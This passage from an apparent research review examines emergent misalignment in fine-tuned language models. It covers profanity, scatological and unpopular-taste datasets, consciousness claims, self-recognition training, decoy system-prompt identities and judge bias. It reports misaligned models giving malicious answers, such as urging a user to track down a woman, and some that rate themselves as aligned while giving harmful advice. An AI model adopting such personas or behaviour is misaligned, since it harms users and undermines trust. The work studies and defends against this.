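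If ordinary sycophancy resembles compliance and deference, distance from the default assistant persona probably explains little of it. Malice doesn't explain it either, since a flatterer may wish the user well. A misbehavior direction that includes sycophancy would then measure something other than distance from the persona or malice.

To find out, researchers could project sycophantic answers from the first turn of a conversation, before any drift, onto the axis. They should separate agreement about facts from agreement about opinions, because the two had nearly unrelated directions in Llama.

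### Harmless characters obtained by training

Some training data changes how a model speaks but not how helpful its answers are. In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (2025), Hunter collected ordinary answers about topics from Wikipedia and had a second model rewrite them with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models then screened out rewrites that were hostile to the reader, derogatory or speculative, leaving about 2,000 examples. Hunter fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these and another on the original polite answers.

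The swearing model lost the assistant's politeness and some of its coherence, but most of its answers fit an ordinary person who swears a lot. When a user complained of boredom, it insulted the user, then asked what was boring and offered to help. When a prompt granted it one wish, it asked in one answer for a body that could experience the physical world, and in another for the complete FBI file on the Doors. In some answers about ruling the world, it proposed a global minimum wage and extreme redistribution of wealth. In a more disturbing answer, it demanded that the user track down a woman who had left, whatever it took.

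The automated judge's scores overstated the harm. Hunter changed the judge's instructions to say that profanity was acceptable, but the judge still gave it lower scores, and the request for the FBI file scored 0 out of 100 for alignment. Hunter then read the 75 answers with the worst scores and considered 10 clearly malicious, 2 merely selfish, and the other 63 (84%) neither. The model trained on polite answers gave no malicious answers. These counts come from one small model and one reader, whose relatives checked ten of the ratings.

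This bias could affect any study that relates harm to distance from the assistant, because if a judge penalizes an unfamiliar manner, measured harm will rise with distance even when real harm does not. The ratings from the judge that Lu and colleagues used for persona-based attacks usually matched a human's, so the bias probably doesn't fully explain their correlation. A judge could still be less accurate with crude but harmless characters, which seldom appear in such attacks.

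Hunter's result shows that a trained model can move away from the assistant's manner and remain mostly harmless. Many people swear while explaining things accurately, so profane training data is only weak evidence of a malicious speaker, and the persona selection model would also predict this result. But Hunter did not record activations, so the result doesn't show whether the harmless profane answers lie near the default or, as the distance reading predicts, far along the misbehavior direction found in models trained on bad advice.

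Other harmless data has had much worse effects. Tagade and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences and averaged four measures of misalignment: factual errors, misaligned answers to open-ended questions, and the two agent scenarios. The average rose from 0.03 in the original model to 0.49. Fine-tuning can cause factual errors by damaging a model's knowledge, but that measure could contribute at most 0.25 to the average, so at least one of the other scores must have risen a lot.

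*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reports that training a model to give scatological answers also caused broad misalignment, on the first attempt. The post suggests, as a very vague explanation, that such data might teach a model to break the norm against mentioning excrement at random. Neither swearing nor a taste for unpopular art is good evidence of malice. The default assistant would not have written any of these datasets, so their effects favor the distance reading, or a version of it in which leaving the assistant persona removes a protection.

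It is unclear why profanity did less damage. Hunter used a model much smaller than GPT-4.1 and checked the answers by hand, while the GPT-4.1 results came from automatic scores. The profane answers were also accurate and useful, so the training may have preserved the assistant's helpfulness while changing its voice. Training the same model on each of the three datasets, and checking the judge's scores on crude answers by hand, would separate these explanations.

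Weckauff and colleagues trained models on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to have consciousness and feelings but still calls itself an AI. Models that had already been trained on bad advice gave fewer harmful answers after this training and rated themselves as less misaligned. When the training came before the bad advice, the rate of harmful answers hardly changed, but the models rated themselves as more misaligned. Training the assistant to deny consciousness after the bad advice reduced harmful answers by a similar amount, while training it to claim self-awareness did not have the same effect.

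Weckauff and colleagues suggest that the datasets for claiming and denying consciousness may both reinforce the standard assistant persona, because in both the assistant reflects on its nature as an AI. But in Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, discussing AI consciousness moved models away from the assistant. The topic alone therefore doesn't determine the effect, and it may matter whether the speaker remains an AI assistant throughout. Weckauff and colleagues measured the change only in combination with bad advice, so their experiment doesn't show how harmful a model would be, or where it would fall on the axis, after learning only to claim consciousness.

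None of these trained characters is both unusually kind and far from the assistant. A model fine-tuned to answer as an angel by default would fill this gap.

### Training a model to recognize its own writing

If leaving the assistant's character causes misbehavior, strengthening that character should reduce it. Tagade and colleagues tested this with 2,000 examples in which a model sees an article and two summaries, one by itself and one by Claude 2.1, and has to pick its own. Almost all their misaligned models had fallen to chance, about 50%, on this task, although the harmful training data had nothing to do with recognizing text.

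Self-recognition training reduced the average misalignment of the GPT-4.1 model trained on unpopular tastes from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. But training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions worked just as well. In Qwen, correct advice worked best and self-recognition training worked least well. The success of self-recognition training is therefore poor evidence that misalignment is a loss of identity.

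Tagade and colleagues suggest that a treatment works by restoring an ability that the harmful training had damaged. In Qwen, training on unpopular tastes and on financial advice had made the model worse at counting words, and practice at counting words then reduced its misalignment. After training on bad medical advice, which had made the model better at counting words, the same practice did not reduce its misalignment.

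Quick recoveries in general may also be overstated because of differences in answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective training, and most of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for these differences. This matters for self-recognition training, where every answer is a single digit, because a model that has learned to reply briefly has less room to say something harmful. Tagade and colleagues partly checked for this in an earlier post, *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment*. They trained Qwen and another open model, Seed-OSS-36B, to pick the longer of two summaries, which requires equally short answers, and the models' misalignment hardly changed. But they measured misalignment with multiple-choice questions about facts, so brevity could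 still affect scores on open-ended questions.

Tagade and colleagues found better evidence for the role of identity when they applied each kind of training before the harmful data instead of after it. In GPT-4.1, only self-recognition training reduced all four measures of misalignment. It was also the only kind that never made misalignment substantially worse in any model, whereas correct financial and medical advice both made Qwen more misaligned after later training on risky financial advice. In Seed-OSS-36B, however, correct medical advice protected against risky financial advice better than self-recognition training did.

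One result in the earlier post casts doubt on the idea that a stronger identity protects a model. In the main experiments, self-recognition training used a different system prompt from the harmful training. When Tagade and colleagues used the same prompt for both, self-recognition training was less protective in GPT-4.1 and Qwen, and in Qwen it increased misalignment. They suggest that the different prompt had created a decoy identity, which absorbed the harmful training in place of the model's usual identity. If so, the defense works by diverting the harm to the decoy rather than by making the assistant more stable.

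Tagade and colleagues also tried to damage the models' identity by training them on the same pairs of summaries, with one labeled at random as the model's own. This increased misalignment in Qwen and Seed-OSS-36B whether it came before or after the harmful training. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the GPT-4.1 versions, so their misalignment could not be measured. The experiment supports a causal role for identity, but random labels could also damage a model in more general ways. Training with random labels on an unrelated task would show how much of the effect depends on confusion about identity.

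By default, the software adds the system prompt "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" to Qwen's training examples. When Tagade and colleagues removed this prompt from the harmful training data but kept it in the tests, misalignment fell for all three datasets reported in the paper, and by more than half for risky financial advice. This fits the explanation that training changes the assistant itself, since the model would associate bad answers given under the assistant's name with that assistant. But one reader of the post had found misalignment in the same model without the prompt, and another pointed out that any text present in both training and testing might have the same effect. Tagade and colleagues had not tested other prompts.

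Tagade and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment destabilizes the assistant's character and does not install a coherent new one. This favors the distance reading, but with no fixed destination for the model. However, the evidence is entirely behavioral, and they compare identity answers with those of the original models, not with those of models fine-tuned on the same amount of harmless data, so some of the instability could come from fine-tuning in general.

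Their own results also suggest that the explanation doesn't cover every case. Training GPT-4.1 on insecure code left its answers to "Who are you?" intact, while training it on unpopular tastes made them inconsistent. The treatments that target identity worked worse after the insecure-code training. This comparison covers only one model and two datasets. The Qwen models that Weckauff and colleagues trained on legal and security advice would be good for repeating it, because they are harmful, identify as aligned, and have open weights. Researchers could measure the models' positions on the original Assistant Axis before and after self-recognition training. If the harm had little to do with distance from the default assistant, the harmful answers should be close to it before the training, and the training should barely reduce the harm.
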